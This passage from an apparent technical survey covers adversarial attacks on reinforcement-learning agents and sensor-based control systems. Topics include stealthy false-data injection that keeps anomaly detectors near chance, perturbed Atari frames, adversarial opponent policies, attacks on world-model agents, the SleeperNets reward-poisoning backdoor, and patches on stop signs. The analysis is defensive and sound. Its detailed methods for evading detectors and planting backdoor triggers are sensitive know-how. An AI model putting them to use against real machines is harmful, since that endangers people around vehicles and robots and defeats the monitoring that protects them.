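This is the usual equation for evaluating a policy, with a minimum added. Zhang and colleagues prove that repeatedly applying the right-hand side to any initial guess at $\tilde V$ converges to the correct values.

The term $\gamma\tilde V(s')$ accounts for later steps. In *Balancing detectability and performance of attacks on the control channel*, Russo and Proutiere (2021) point out that many published attacks minimise only the immediate reward and so do less damage than they could. The full calculation requires knowing the policy, the transition probabilities and the rewards. It also requires few enough states to enumerate, so experiments on large trained policies have to approximate it.

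### Why the defender may have no best policy

An invented example with two rooms shows what the attacker can do. In room A, a robot that goes left earns 1 and arrives in room B, while going right earns nothing and leaves it where it is. In room B the directions are reversed:

$$A\xrightarrow{\text{left},\;1}B\qquad A\xrightarrow{\text{right},\;0}A\qquad B\xrightarrow{\text{right},\;1}A\qquad B\xrightarrow{\text{left},\;0}B$$

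The discount factor is 0.9, and the attacker can make either room look like the other.

| Policy | Value from A and B, no attack | Value from A and B, best attack |
|---|---|---|
| Left in A, right in B | 10 and 10 | 0 and 0 |
| Always left | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Left with probability 0.5, whatever it observes | 5 and 5 | 5 and 5 |
| Left with probability 0.53, whatever it observes | 5.01 and 4.95 | 5.01 and 4.95 |

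The first policy is perfect without an attack, but when the attacker swaps the rooms' appearances, the robot goes the wrong way at every step. Choosing by coin toss earns half as much as the first policy does without an attack, but the attacker can't reduce those earnings. The same happens in Zhang and colleagues' three-state example, where the best ordinary policy earns nothing under attack and a random policy is unaffected.

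An ordinary MDP always has a deterministic policy that does at least as well as any random one. This example does not, because the coin toss beats all four deterministic policies from both rooms. No random policy is best from both rooms either. Going left slightly more than half the time raises the value from A and lowers it from B, and going right more often does the opposite. Responding to the observation doesn't remove this trade-off, because the attacker can show the policy the same room at every step. Zhang and colleagues prove more generally that a state-adversarial MDP may have no optimal stationary policy, meaning no fixed rule from the current observation to action probabilities that does at least as well as every other rule from every state. When there is no such policy, the designer has to decide which states matter most.

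The theorem covers only policies without memory. If the rewards in the example were reliable and the robot could remember them, after one step it could identify which room it was in. It could then ignore its camera and earn 9 or 10.

Even without an optimal policy, a designer can limit the damage. Zhang and colleagues bound the loss in value by the amount that a false observation can shift the action probabilities:

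$$\max_s\left[V^{\pi}(s)-\tilde V(s)\right]\le\alpha\,\max_s\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}D_{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s),\pi(\cdot\mid\hat s)\big)$$

$$\alpha=2\left[1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right]\max|R|$$

The total variation distance $D_{TV}$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to any set of actions. It runs from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1. For the coin toss the distance is 0, so the bound correctly gives no loss.

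The bound can be very loose. In the two-room example, $\alpha$ is 182. A policy that goes the right way with probability 0.6 has a distance of 0.2, which gives a bound of 36.4, but the attack reduces the policy's value by only 2, from 6 to 4. No policy in this example can lose more than 10, so the bound is informative only when the distance is below about 0.055. The bound is more useful as a guide to training, and Zhang and colleagues built a method that penalises policies whose action probabilities change sharply under small changes in the input.

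### Leading a robot to a decoy

An attacker who wants a robot to reach a particular place may have only one chance to interfere, perhaps by altering navigation beacons before the robot arrives. *Optimal sensor deception in stochastic environments with partial observability* (Rahmani, Ghosh and Hasnayeen, 2025) studies this problem in a POMDP. Each state $s$ produces an observation $O(s)$, such as the colour of a nearby beacon, and several states may produce the same observation.

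The robot follows a finite-state controller, a table of rules with a small memory. Given memory node $n$ and observation $o$, it takes action $g(n,o)$ and moves to memory node $m(n,o)$. Before the robot starts, the attacker chooses a replacement $\alpha(o)$ for each observation $o$ and cannot change it later. Each replacement has a weight, and the total weight must stay within a fixed limit. The attacker knows the controller, the map and the probabilities of the robot's movements.

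For any one set of replacements, the robot's probability of reaching the decoy comes from a system of linear equations. Let $z(s,n)$ be that probability from state $s$ with memory $n$, and let $\hat o=\alpha(O(s))$ be the altered observation. At the decoy $z=1$, and elsewhere

$$z(s,n)=\sum_{s'}T\big(s,g(n,\hat o),s'\big)\,z\big(s',m(n,\hat o)\big)$$

Choosing the best set is much harder. Rahmani and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard by showing that it contains the knapsack problem, in which someone must pack the most valuable items without exceeding a weight limit. Each item represents an observation, its weight represents the effort needed to alter that observation, and its value represents the resulting gain in the probability of reaching the decoy. No known method solves every instance of an NP-hard problem in time that grows polynomially with its size.

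The attack is written as a mixed-integer linear program, a standard format for optimisation software. Yes-or-no variables represent which observation replaces which, and continuous variables represent the probabilities. One constraint prevents the attack from replacing the observation at the starting point, because the robot knows where it begins.

The main test uses a five-by-five grid. The robot starts in one corner and must deliver an item to the opposite corner while avoiding a hazardous cell in the centre, which serves as the decoy. Each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and otherwise slips sideways. Seven range sensors each cover part of the grid, and the remaining cells produce a blank observation. Without an attack, the robot enters the hazardous cell with probability 0.085. Replacing one observation, so that a signal meaning "go east" becomes one meaning "go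 north", raises this to 0.720. A second replacement raises it to 0.861, and further ones add almost nothing.

NP-hardness gives the robot little protection here. With one replacement allowed, there are seven observations to alter and seven substitutes for each, so an attacker could try all 49 combinations. The proof is about finding the best attack in the hardest cases, and an attacker may need only a good one. For a 45-by-45 grid with the same layout, however, the program had more than 1.6 million variables and 6.2 million constraints.

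The robot is also an easy target because its controller never checks whether a series of observations is plausible. Liu and Zhu (2023), in *Dynamic Information Manipulation Game*, consider a controller that does keep a belief state. Their attacker chooses what the controller observes but cannot alter the probabilities of the hidden state. They derive a tight upper bound on the change in the controller's performance by tracing how the false observations distort its belief. The model assumes that the controller cannot detect the manipulation, since a single observation can update a belief without showing whether the observation is genuine. Over many steps, though, a detector can compare the observations with those expected from the machine's normal behaviour.

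### Small changes and undetectable changes

Many attacks limit the size of each change to avoid detection. Russo and Proutiere argue that this limit doesn't make an attack undetectable, because detection also depends on the method used and on how much the system normally varies. A one-centimetre error stands out in a machine that normally repeats its movements to within a millimetre, but ordinary noise can hide the same error in a machine whose movements normally vary by ten centimetres.

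They study an attacker who intercepts commands. The policy chooses action $a$, the attacker replaces it with $\bar a$, and the victim sees only the state that follows. The victim can therefore compare the state changes it observes with those its own commands should have caused. Russo and Proutiere measure detectability by the average information that each step provides about the attack:

$$I=E\left[D_{KL}\big(P_{\text{attack}}(\cdot\mid s,a)\,\|\,P(\cdot\mid s,a)\big)\right]$$

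$P$ is the normal distribution of the next state after action $a$, and $P_{\text{attack}}$ is its distribution under attack. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{KL}$ measures how easily an observer can tell that data came from the first distribution and not the second. If a detector raises a false alarm only once in $N$ steps on average, then for large $N$ its worst-case average delay in noticing an attack is at least about

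$$\frac{\ln N}{I}$$

Suppose an altered command shifts a robot's next position by a tenth of the standard deviation of its usual random movement. If that movement is normally distributed, $I$ is $0.1^2/2=0.005$. If the robot takes ten steps a second and the detector raises one false alarm per million steps (about 28 hours), detection takes at least 4.6 minutes. If the standard deviation were ten times smaller, the same shift would give an $I$ of 0.5, and the minimum delay would fall to about three seconds.

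The attacker can use this measure either to do the most damage while keeping $I$ below a limit or to find the least detectable attack that reduces the victim's reward to a chosen level. Random attacks are generally better than deterministic ones for both purposes. Mixing altered commands with genuine ones keeps the distribution of the next state closer to normal.

Russo and Proutiere tested the idea on a simulated warehouse that orders stock under uncertain demand. They compared an attack limited by the size of each change with a random attack limited by $I$, and set the limits so the two did similar damage. The random attack took roughly three times as long to detect. In a second simulation, of a two-dimensional linear system, they gradually increased the weight the attacker placed on damage. The attack became more harmful and easier to detect, and beyond a weight of about 0.373 no stealthy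 attack existed.

For the best attack of this kind, the attacker must measure the state and know the victim's policy and the system's dynamics, or learn an attack by trial and error. Damage and detectability are so closely linked because the victim's observations remain true. Russo and Proutiere leave attacks on observations to future work.

### Hiding a growing error

An attacker who falsifies the readings a controller uses can also falsify the readings that an anomaly detector checks. Khazraei, Pfister and Pajic (2022), in *Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems*, analysed this case for machines that steer by a camera and other sensors, with a controller that tries to keep the machine near an operating point, such as the centre of a lane. They call an attack $\epsilon$-stealthy if, at every time, no detector's probability of raising an alarm during the attack exceeds its false-alarm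 probability by more than $\epsilon$, so at $\epsilon=0$ no detector can do better than guessing.

A simplified example shows how an attack can approach this limit. Let $x_t$ be a machine's distance in metres from its target, $y_t$ the reported distance, $u_t$ the controller's correction and $w_t$ random noise:

$$x_{t+1}=1.1x_t+u_t+w_t,\qquad u_t=-0.9y_t$$

Left alone, the machine drifts 10% further from the target at each step. With true readings, the controller cuts any deviation to a fifth of its size. The attacker subtracts a false offset $s_t$ from the reading and makes the offset grow just as the uncontrolled machine would:

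$$y_t=x_t-s_t,\qquad s_{t+1}=1.1s_t$$

Substituting these into the first equation gives $y_{t+1}=0.2y_t+w_t$, the same equation the readings follow without an attack. The controller keeps the reported position near zero while the true position, $y_t+s_t$, moves further and further from zero. An offset that starts at one millimetre reaches 13.8 metres after 100 steps.

The only evidence is the one-millimetre jump when the attack begins. If $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the complete series of readings with and without the attack, the theory limits a detector's advantage over guessing to

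$$\epsilon=\sqrt{1-e^{-D}}$$

With noise of one centimetre, $D$ is 0.005 and the advantage is at most 7 percentage points, however long the detector runs. Starting from a tenth of a millimetre lowers this limit to 0.7 points and delays the damage by only about 24 steps. The detector gets almost all its information at the start of this attack, whereas in the attack on commands it got more at every step. The attacker can therefore become harder to detect by starting smaller and waiting longer to do the same damage.

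The result requires the machine to be unstable without correct control, so that the hidden offset grows, and the controlled system to be stable, so that the reported state soon returns to the detector's expected path. A controller that settles faster therefore makes this attack easier to hide. Making the controller less stable wouldn't solve the problem, because the machine would then fail even without an attack.

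Khazraei and Pajic (2023), in *Vulnerability Analysis of Nonlinear Control Systems to Stealthy False Data Injection Attacks*, extended the argument to a broader class of non-linear systems, without modelling a camera separately. Their stability condition compares two copies of the controlled system that start in different states and receive the same disturbances. The gap between them must shrink exponentially:

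$$\lVert x_t-x'_t\rVert\le\kappa\,\lVert x_0-x'_0\rVert\,\lambda^t,\qquad \lambda<1$$

The proof requires that, without feedback, some pairs of nearby starting states move arbitrarily far apart. It also requires some noise in the movement or the measurements, because without noise a detector could in theory notice any change.

### What the attacker has to know

Some of the theorems require more of the attacker than others. In all of them, "dynamics" means the equations that describe how the machine moves.

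| Result | Attacker's knowledge | Condition on the system, besides instability without control | What the attacker can achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khazraei and colleagues, main theorem | Dynamics and a running estimate of the true state | Controlled system stable enough to outweigh its non-linearity | Large damage, with detection close to chance if the estimate is exact |
| The same attack, weaker condition | The same | Controlled system exponentially stable | Large damage, but possibly easier to detect |
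| Attack planned in advance | Dynamics only | Stability requirement rises with the intended damage | A trade-off between damage and stealth |
| Linear dynamics and linear controller | Dynamics only | Stable controlled system and small errors in the camera's position estimate | Unlimited damage, with detection close to chance |
| Khazraei and Pajic, full knowledge | Exact state, commands, dynamics and sensor model | Gap between copies shrinks exponentially | Unlimited damage, with detection as close to chance as the attacker likes |
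| Khazraei and Pajic, partial knowledge | Imperfect state estimate, dynamics, sensor model and the controller's rules, but not its current commands | A stronger version that also allows for different inputs | Large damage, with stealth that depends on the accuracy of the estimate |

Attacking a linear system takes less knowledge because the offset grows in the same way whatever state the machine is in. In a non-linear system, the offset's growth depends on the machine's true state, so the attacker has to track that state.

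The camera-based attacks do not require knowledge of the neural network that interprets the images, but the attacker must replace the images with those the camera would have taken from the false position and alter the other sensors' readings to match. Khazraei and colleagues doubt that laser spoofing or similar physical methods could do this. They assume instead that the attacker changes the images inside the system, for example through modified camera firmware. That requires breaking into the vehicle's electronics, a much stronger assumption than placing a patch beside the road. The theorems also cover only detectors that rely on the readings under attack, so an independent sensor that the attacker cannot reach could reveal the true position.

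### Pendulum, car and drone

Khazraei and colleagues simulated a pendulum that a controller balances upright using a camera and a sensor for its angular speed. Their attack drove the pendulum into the unsafe region. When the attacker's estimate of the pendulum's state was less accurate, the readings were easier for the detector to flag, as the theory predicts.

They also simulated a car travelling at 25 metres per second, whose learned controller kept it in its lane. The attack shifted the camera image sideways and falsified the heading. An initial false heading of 0.001 radians implies a drift of 2.5 centimetres a second, or 75 centimetres after half a minute. The sign of the initial offset determined on which side the car left its lane. Over 1,000 runs, two standard detectors raised alarms about as often during the attack as before it, when their false-alarm rate was 5%.

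These simulations don't clearly confirm the theorems, because the published numbers don't clearly meet their conditions. For the pendulum, a quantity that must stay below 0.057 comes to at least 0.066. For the car, the two sides of the corresponding inequality are both about 0.032, although the paper reports a comfortable margin. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so an attack can work even when they aren't met, and the simulations are best read as separate evidence that these attacks worked.

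In *Learning-Based Vulnerability Analysis of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Khazraei, Hallyburton and colleagues trained neural networks to generate the false readings. The training rewarded errors in the system's estimate of its own state and penalised high scores on a chi-squared detector, which measures how far the readings depart from the system's predictions. One network used the system's latest state estimate during the attack, and the other used only sensor readings. The table gives the share of 100 runs in which the longest-trained networks reached each deviation without detection.

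| Machine and deviation | With the state estimate | With sensor readings only |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum falls over | 100% | 100% |
| Car 10 metres from the lane centre | 100% | 100% |
| Car 14 metres from the lane centre | 99% | 82% |
| Drone 1 metre off its hovering point along one axis | 68% | 10% |
| Drone 3 metres off along the same axis | 0% | 0% |

The attacks on the pendulum and the drone altered every sensor reading, but the attack on the car altered only the readings of its sideways position and heading. The drone, with 12 state variables and strongly non-linear dynamics, was the hardest to move without detection. Attacks based on a linear approximation did worse on both machines where the researchers tried them. They tilted the pendulum to 45 degrees in only 14% of runs and never to 60 degrees, because the approximation becomes inaccurate far from the upright position and the detector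 flags the attack.

In the driving simulator CARLA, networks trained on a simple path made a car crash on more complex routes by falsifying only its satellite position. The detector's score jumped only when the car hit something. These results are weaker than the theorems in one respect, because the networks learned to evade one type of detector and another type might have detected the attack.

Khazraei's doctoral dissertation, *Vulnerability Analysis of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2023), applied the approach to simulated drones that use a visual marker to land or that follow a ground vehicle. The attack alters the camera's view of the marker and the other sensor readings together, so they remain consistent.

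In all of these attacks on unstable machines, the false signal starts small and grows with the machine's true deviation. A proof that a controller tolerates every disturbance up to a fixed size therefore no longer applies once the signal exceeds that size.

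## Laboratory experiments on policies trained by trial and error

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error. The policy acts, the environment returns a reward, and a training algorithm makes the actions that led to high rewards more likely. Researchers usually call the resulting program an agent. In most of the experiments below, the attack comes after training, when the policy no longer changes. Some attackers can rewrite everything the agent observes, while others can only move around in the same simulated space. A few have access to the training.

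### Altered frames in video games

Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, attacked agents that played four Atari games from the screen image alone. Each agent received the last four frames, shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels with brightness between 0 and 1. The attack altered every frame $x$ by adding

$$\eta=\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x)\big)$$

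$J$ rises as the policy becomes less likely to choose the action it currently ranks highest. The gradient shows whether brightening or darkening a pixel raises $J$, and the attack changes each pixel's value by $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises it.

In many cases, an $\epsilon$ of 0.001 cut the agent's score by half or more. Ordinary image formats store brightness in steps of 1/255, or about 0.004, so saving an altered frame this way erases the change. An attacker would have to insert the change into the software after the camera had digitised the scene. A version of the attack that changed a few pixels by a large amount did even more damage, and is closer to something a person could do physically. In Pong, it added a false ball below the real one.

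Huang and colleagues also tested attackers who could not read the agent's internals. These attackers trained their own agent on the same game and used its gradients instead. The attack was weaker, especially when the two agents had learned by different algorithms, but it still lowered scores substantially in most games.

Altering every frame is wasteful, because many moments don't matter. While the ball in Pong is far from the paddle, a wrong move costs nothing. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, therefore attacked only when the agent strongly preferred one action to another:

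$$c(s)=\max_a \pi(a\mid s)-\min_a \pi(a\mid s)$$

When $c(s)$ reached a threshold, the attack altered the frame to make the agent take the action it had ranked lowest. Across five Atari games, attacking a quarter of the steps did as much damage on average as attacking all of them.

Their second attack tried to lead the agent to a chosen state of the game. The attacker used a video-prediction model to forecast the frames that would follow different sequences of actions, and searched for the sequence whose forecast ended closest to the target. The attacker then altered the current frame to make the agent take the first action, and planned again from the new frame. For targets fewer than 40 steps away, this succeeded more than 70% of the time in three of the five games. It did worse in the other two, where enemies appear at random and the forecasts were less accurate. Unpredictable traffic would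 presumably make it similarly difficult to lead a car to a particular place.

### Opponents that win by lying down

An attacker near a robot can also walk in front of it. In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues tested whether movement alone could defeat a trained agent. They used simulated humanoid robots that other researchers had trained for at least 680 million steps against earlier versions of their opponents. They then trained a new opponent against each robot for 20 million steps. The new opponent learned by playing the robot, without access to the robot's internals.

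In one game, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. An ordinary blocker won 47% of the games, while the new blocker won 86%. The new blocker never stood up. It lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without being touched.

To find out why, the researchers fixed the runner's reading of its opponent's position at a typical starting value, so that the runner could no longer see what the blocker was doing. The runner then won 99% of its games against the new blocker, but lost 78% of its games against an ordinary one. Unfamiliar behaviour doesn't explain the new blocker's success, because a blocker that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of the time.

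The attack worked less well when the opponent had less freedom. In a sumo game, falling over means losing, so the opponent learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One robot fell over in 88% of its attempts to tackle the kneeling opponent, but two others lost to it less often than to ordinary opponents. The opponent also won far fewer games when the sumo wrestlers had four-legged bodies. Describing the joint positions of a four-legged body takes 15 numbers, compared with 24 for a humanoid, so the opponent controlled less of what its victim observed.

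Training the runner further against the new blocker cut that blocker's win rate from 87% to about 10%. Gleave and colleagues then trained another blocker against the improved runner. It won at least as often as the first had, but did so by lying on the ground and tripping the runner. They think this change in method suggests that retraining had removed the runner's weakness to confusing postures, and that training against many varied opponents might go further.

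In these games, one side's gain is the other's loss. Gleave and colleagues chose not to study driving because it depends on cooperation, so even the best possible driving policy may be exploitable. For example, a pedestrian can always stop a careful car by stepping into the road.

### Training the attacker

Finding the best false observations against a fixed policy is a Markov decision process, as the previous section explained. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, therefore trained the attacker by reinforcement learning too. This training required running the agent many times, but it didn't require the agent's gradients.

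The agents controlled four simulated bodies and earned reward by moving them forward. They received numerical readings of the body's state, 11 for the one-legged Hopper and 111 for the four-legged Ant. The attacker could shift every reading by a small amount. The table gives average scores over 50 runs. Of the five simpler attacks, the strongest used a separately trained estimate of how much each action was worth.

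| Body | No attack | Random noise | Strongest simpler attack | Learned attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,167 | 2,101 | 794 | 636 |
| Walker2d | 4,472 | 3,007 | 1,336 | 1,086 |
| Ant | 5,687 | 5,261 | 268 | −872 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,117 | 5,486 | 489 | −660 |

The simpler attack nearly stopped Ant and HalfCheetah, while the learned attacker made them move backwards, which gives a negative score. Random noise lowered Ant's score by only 7%, so a developer who had tested it with noise alone would have judged it robust.

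Adding attacks to the training, an obvious remedy, failed badly in the 2020 paper by Zhang and colleagues. A Hopper agent attacked in half of its training steps scored only 174 even when it was not under attack, compared with 3,168 after ordinary training. The paper's own method, the penalty on sharp changes in action, worked much better. The 2021 paper also trained the agent and the learned attacker in alternation and gave the agent a memory. The next table shows each agent's score without an attack, followed by its score under the strongest of the six attacks.

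| Body | Ordinary training | 2020 penalty | 2021 method with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,167 → 636 | 3,705 → 1,076 | 3,291 → 1,772 |
| Walker2d | 4,472 → 1,086 | 4,487 → 2,908 | 3,842 → 3,239 |
| Ant | 5,687 → −872 | 4,292 → 2,511 | 5,359 → 3,765 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,117 → −660 | 3,632 → 3,028 | 6,157 → 4,806 |

Under attack, the agents in the last column still earned between 56% and 72% of what an ordinary agent earns when it is not attacked. Without an attack, they scored lower than ordinary agents on three of the four bodies. Agents with memory but no robust training had little protection, and one such agent, on HalfCheetah, fell to a score of −886.

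In some of the 2020 paper's results, the penalty appears to restore nearly all of the performance lost to attacks. A simulated humanoid trained with one version of the penalty scored 6,624 without an attack and 6,074 under the strongest attack tried, while an ordinary agent fell from 5,271 to 884. But these tests predate the learned attacker, and the 2021 experiments did not include the humanoid. In Pong, changing each pixel by at most one brightness level cut an ordinary agent's score from the maximum of 21 to the minimum of −21, while an agent trained with the penalty stayed at 21.

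### A left turn across traffic

In *Less is More*, Fan, Lei and colleagues (2024) measured collisions, because a walking body can lose points without doing anything dangerous. Their agent drives a simulated car turning left at a junction without traffic lights. It observes its own speed and direction, and the distance, bearing, speed and direction of the six nearest vehicles. It controls only acceleration and braking. It is rewarded for speed and penalised for collisions.

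The attacker is a second trained policy. At each of up to 30 steps, it chooses whether to attack and selects a target acceleration for the car. A gradient method then searches for a small change in the observations that will make the driving agent choose that acceleration. The attacker is rewarded only for a collision. An attacker rewarded for reducing the driving agent's reward might just slow the car down. This attacker learns when to attack, whereas Lin and colleagues had used a fixed rule.

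Fan and colleagues tested agents trained with four algorithms. The ranges below go from the least to the most affected agent, across 100 test runs each.

| Attack | Average number of attacked steps | Runs ending in a collision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0–20% |
| Observations altered to induce random accelerations | 22–26 | 38–76% |
| Observations altered at every step, with learned choice of acceleration | 17–23 | 79–100% |
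| Observations altered at learned moments, with learned choice of acceleration | 2.0–3.4 | 88–98% |
| Direct control of acceleration at learned moments | 1.6–3.9 | 94–100% |

Two or three false observations were therefore almost as effective as taking over the accelerator. In lighter traffic, the same attack caused collisions in 64% to 84% of runs, presumably because there were fewer cars to hit.

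The agents were easy targets. They had trained for only 12,000 steps, and one crashed in a fifth of its runs without an attack. Fan and colleagues describe the attack as black-box because the attacker sees only the agent's observations and actions. But the methods that compute the false observations, including the one Huang and colleagues used, use a model's gradients, so the attacker needs either the agent's internals or a good substitute for them.

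### Agents with a world model

Some newer agents also learn a world model, a network that predicts what will happen after each action. The agent practises on sequences this model generates. While acting, the agent keeps an internal state that combines the latest image with a memory of earlier ones, so a false image may continue to affect its behaviour after the attack has stopped.

Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *ARB4WM*, tested four agents of this type, all variants of a design called Dreamer, on 20 simulated tasks such as pressing a button with a robot arm and balancing a pole on a cart. They used white-box attacks with five different aims:

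- pushing the agent's choice of action away from its normal choice
- making the choice more random
- lowering the agent's estimate of how well it is doing
- moving its internal state away from the true one
- making that state disagree with what the world model had predicted

Across the 80 pairs of agent and task, lowering the agent's estimate of its prospects did the most damage in 32 pairs, and making its choices more random did the most in 28. The two attacks on the internal state and its predictions were each the most damaging in only four pairs, although they were far more harmful than random noise. On the robot-arm tasks, for example, the attack on predictions reduced the success rate, averaged over a range of attack strengths, to between 39% and 66%, compared with 63% to 93% under random noise.

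On four of the tasks, the attack on predictions lowered scores more when it came early in a run than when it came late. Average scores were 51–61% of the maximum when the attack altered every frame, 69–76% when it altered only the first half of each run, and 78–83% when it altered only the second half. Zhang, Tan and colleagues attribute the gap between the two halves to errors stored in the agent's memory. The experiment can't distinguish this from the simpler explanation that a body knocked off balance early spends the rest of the run in a bad position.

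When the attack altered every fourth frame, scores stayed at 93–96%, about the same as with random noise. Lin and colleagues did full damage by altering the same share of frames, but they chose which frames to alter, whereas this attack followed a fixed schedule. The comparison only suggests that timing matters, because the agents and tasks also differed. It is consistent with the driving experiment, where a few well-timed changes were enough.

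Compressing or smoothing each image before the agent saw it recovered part of the lost score, but less when the attacker accounted for this step. Smoothing helped least in the pole-balancing task, possibly because it blurred the thin pole that the agent had to watch. On a reaching task, false images computed against one agent also worked on the other three, so an attacker may not need access to the internals of the agent under attack. The damage depended heavily on which agent the attacker used to compute the images.

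These figures may understate what a determined attacker could do, because Zhang, Tan and colleagues fixed the settings of each attack in advance. *WMAttack* (2026) instead searches automatically for the most damaging settings. The attacks it found reduced the scores of world-model agents playing Atari games by 52% in Assault and 97% in Bank Heist.

### Corrupting the rewards

An attacker with access to training can plant a backdoor in the agent by adding a trigger to a few training observations and altering the rewards so that one chosen action earns the highest reward whenever the trigger is present. Earlier attacks did this with a fixed reward for the chosen action and an equal penalty for any other.

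A fixed bonus can be too small to change what the agent learns. For example, suppose the attacker wants a car to accelerate whenever it sees the trigger. Accelerating leads to a crash and no future rewards, while braking leads to future rewards worth 9. With a bonus of 1 for accelerating and a fine of 1 for braking, accelerating is worth $1+0=1$ and braking is worth $-1+9=8$, so the car learns to brake. A bonus large enough to reverse this could lead the agent to take detours to collect it, revealing that something is wrong.

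Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024), in *SleeperNets*, make the altered reward depend on the situation. If the trigger is present at step $t$, the new reward is

$$r'_t=\mathbf{1}[a_t=a^{+}]-\gamma V(s_{t+1})$$

The first term is 1 if the agent takes the chosen action $a^{+}$ and 0 otherwise. The second term subtracts the value of everything that comes later. In the example, accelerating is now worth $1-0+0=1$ and braking $0-9+9=0$, so the car learns to accelerate regardless of the consequences. The attack also adjusts the reward for the previous step, so that reaching an observation with the trigger is worth exactly as much as reaching the same observation without it. The agent therefore has no reason to seek out or avoid the trigger.

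Rathbun and colleagues prove that an agent that learns the best policy for these altered rewards will always take the chosen action when the trigger is present, and will otherwise perform as well as an agent trained without the attack. The proof assumes that the trigger never occurs naturally and that the attacker knows the values $V$. In practice, the attacker estimates these values after an episode ends, using the rewards the agent went on to receive.

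They tested the attack on six simulated tasks, including merging on a motorway, steering a robot car and trading bitcoin. The agents took the attacker's chosen action every time the trigger was present, and without it they earned at least 96.5% of the normal return. On the merging task, two earlier attacks that could alter only observations and rewards succeeded 57% and 0.2% of the time. In the game Breakout, the new attack altered only 0.001% of the observations.

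The attacker must have broken into the computer on which the agent trains and be able to read and rewrite the agent's observations and rewards. The altered rewards can become very large, so a developer who checks for outliers might notice the attack. The success rate measures only how often the agent chose the intended action after the researchers digitally added the trigger to its observations. It doesn't measure how often a printed trigger would work in front of a camera, or how often the action would cause a crash.

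Other attacks change only the rewards and try to replace the agent's whole policy with one the attacker prefers. In *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026) work out when this takes little total change to the rewards. They study linear MDPs, in which the rewards and the transition probabilities are both weighted sums of a fixed set of features. The total change counts as small if it grows more slowly than $T$, the number of episodes over which the agent learns, so that the average change per episode shrinks towards zero.

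To test a target policy $\pi^{\dagger}$, they look for false rewards that give the largest possible margin $\epsilon$ satisfying

$$Q^{\dagger}(s,\pi^{\dagger}(s))\ \ge\ Q^{\dagger}(s,a)+\epsilon\qquad\text{for every other action } a$$

in every state that the target policy can reach. $Q^{\dagger}(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ under the false rewards. The rewards for the target policy's own actions must stay as they are, and the false rewards must respect the same size limit as real ones. A cheap attack exists exactly when the largest margin is above zero. In that case, the attacker pays only when the agent departs from the target policy, and a competent learner does so less and less often as training continues.

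The features that a learning algorithm uses can make some of an attacker's targets impossible. Suppose a robot chooses between slow, medium and fast, and its learning algorithm assumes that a graph of reward against speed is a straight line. The true rewards are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. An attacker who wants the robot to go fast can leave the 0.2 alone and report 0 for slow and 0.1 for medium. No false rewards that fit a straight line can make medium the only best choice, because a straight line is never highest only in the middle. A robot that learned a separate reward for each speed would lack this protection.

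When the margin is zero or negative, the proof shows that at least one standard learning algorithm, though not necessarily all, resists every low-effort attack. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues also built linear approximations of more complex tasks, and found that those their test classed as vulnerable were markedly easier to poison. They warn that the guarantee may not extend from the approximation to the original task. The result also does not rule out a backdoor like the one in *SleeperNets*, which alters observations as well as rewards.

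### From simulated tasks to machines

The driving agent receives the positions and speeds of other vehicles directly as numbers. In a real car with a modular pipeline, a detector and a tracker produce these numbers, and a roadside attacker would have to cause the right errors in their output for several vehicles at the right moment. The tracker might also smooth out a false reading that lasts only two or three steps. The collision rates of 88% to 98% therefore apply to an attacker who already has access to the software. Such an attacker might be able to send commands directly to the accelerator, which worked slightly better in the same experiment. The main reason to falsify observations instead would be to make the attack harder to detect.

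Gleave and colleagues' opponents are more realistic in this respect, since they only move their own bodies. However, they need extensive training against the exact policy they are meant to defeat. Nobody could run 20 million steps against a delivery robot in the street, but someone who had copied its software could do so in a simulator. The victim policies also received the exact positions of the opponent's joints, whereas a real robot would have to estimate these from images. It's unclear whether this would help or hinder an attacker, because estimation might obscure the confusing postures but would also add a vision model that the attacker could fool.

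The failure rates depend on the simulator, the training and the limits on the attacker, so they are poor estimates of the risk to any real machine. Comparisons within one experiment are more likely to carry over, because only the attack or the defence changes. Blinding the runner, for instance, identified the cause of its defeats, and that test would be hard to repeat with a car in traffic. The gap between random noise and the learned attacker also gives developers a practical reason to train an attacker against their own policy before releasing it, even if no outsider could get the same access.

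## Simulated driving: when a fooled model makes the car misbehave

The collision rates in the previous section came from small agents that received other cars' positions as numbers. The simulations in this section include more of a car's software, so they can test whether an error in one model affects the steering and brakes.

In 2023, Wang and colleagues asked whether printed patterns that make a detector miss a stop sign would also make a car drive through the junction. Researchers had already published several such patterns, but they had judged each one only by the share of camera frames in which the detector failed.

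### Stop signs that the detector missed

Wang and colleagues tested four object detectors: Faster R-CNN and three versions of YOLO, a family of faster detectors. They chose the strongest published attacks on each, which gave five attack-detector pairs using three attack methods. They printed full-size signs, stood them beside a real road and filmed them with a phone along the path a car would take, from 45 metres away to 4. Earlier researchers had moved the camera straight towards the sign, which a car in its lane doesn't do. From the videos, they calculated the detection rate for each of nine distance ranges.

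The researchers then applied these rates in a driving simulator. The simulator supplied a correct detection of the sign in every frame, and the researchers randomly deleted the same share of detections as the real detector had missed at that distance. A tracker, a planner and a controller processed the remaining detections. The simulated car made ten runs each at 25, 30 and 35 miles per hour.

The most successful pattern, used against YOLO v2, had a component-level success rate of 71.2%, and the average across the five pairs was about 45%. But the car stopped for the altered signs at every speed at which it stopped for an ordinary one.

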